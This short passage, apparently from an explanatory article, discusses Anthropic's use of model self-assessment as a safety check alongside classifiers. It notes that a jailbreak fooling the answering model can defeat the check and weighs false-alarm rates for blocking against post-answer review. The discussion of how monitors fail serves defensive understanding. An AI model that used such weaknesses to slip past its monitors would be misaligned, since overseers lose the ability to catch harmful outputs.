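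Like any check by the answering model, self-assessment may fail when a jailbreak has fooled that model, but Anthropic uses it in addition to its other classifiers. A false-alarm rate of 1% would also be too high for blocking, since it is 20 times the share of requests that the final system in the January paper flagged. That rate is more acceptable for a check that runs after the answer and helps people decide which conversations to review.
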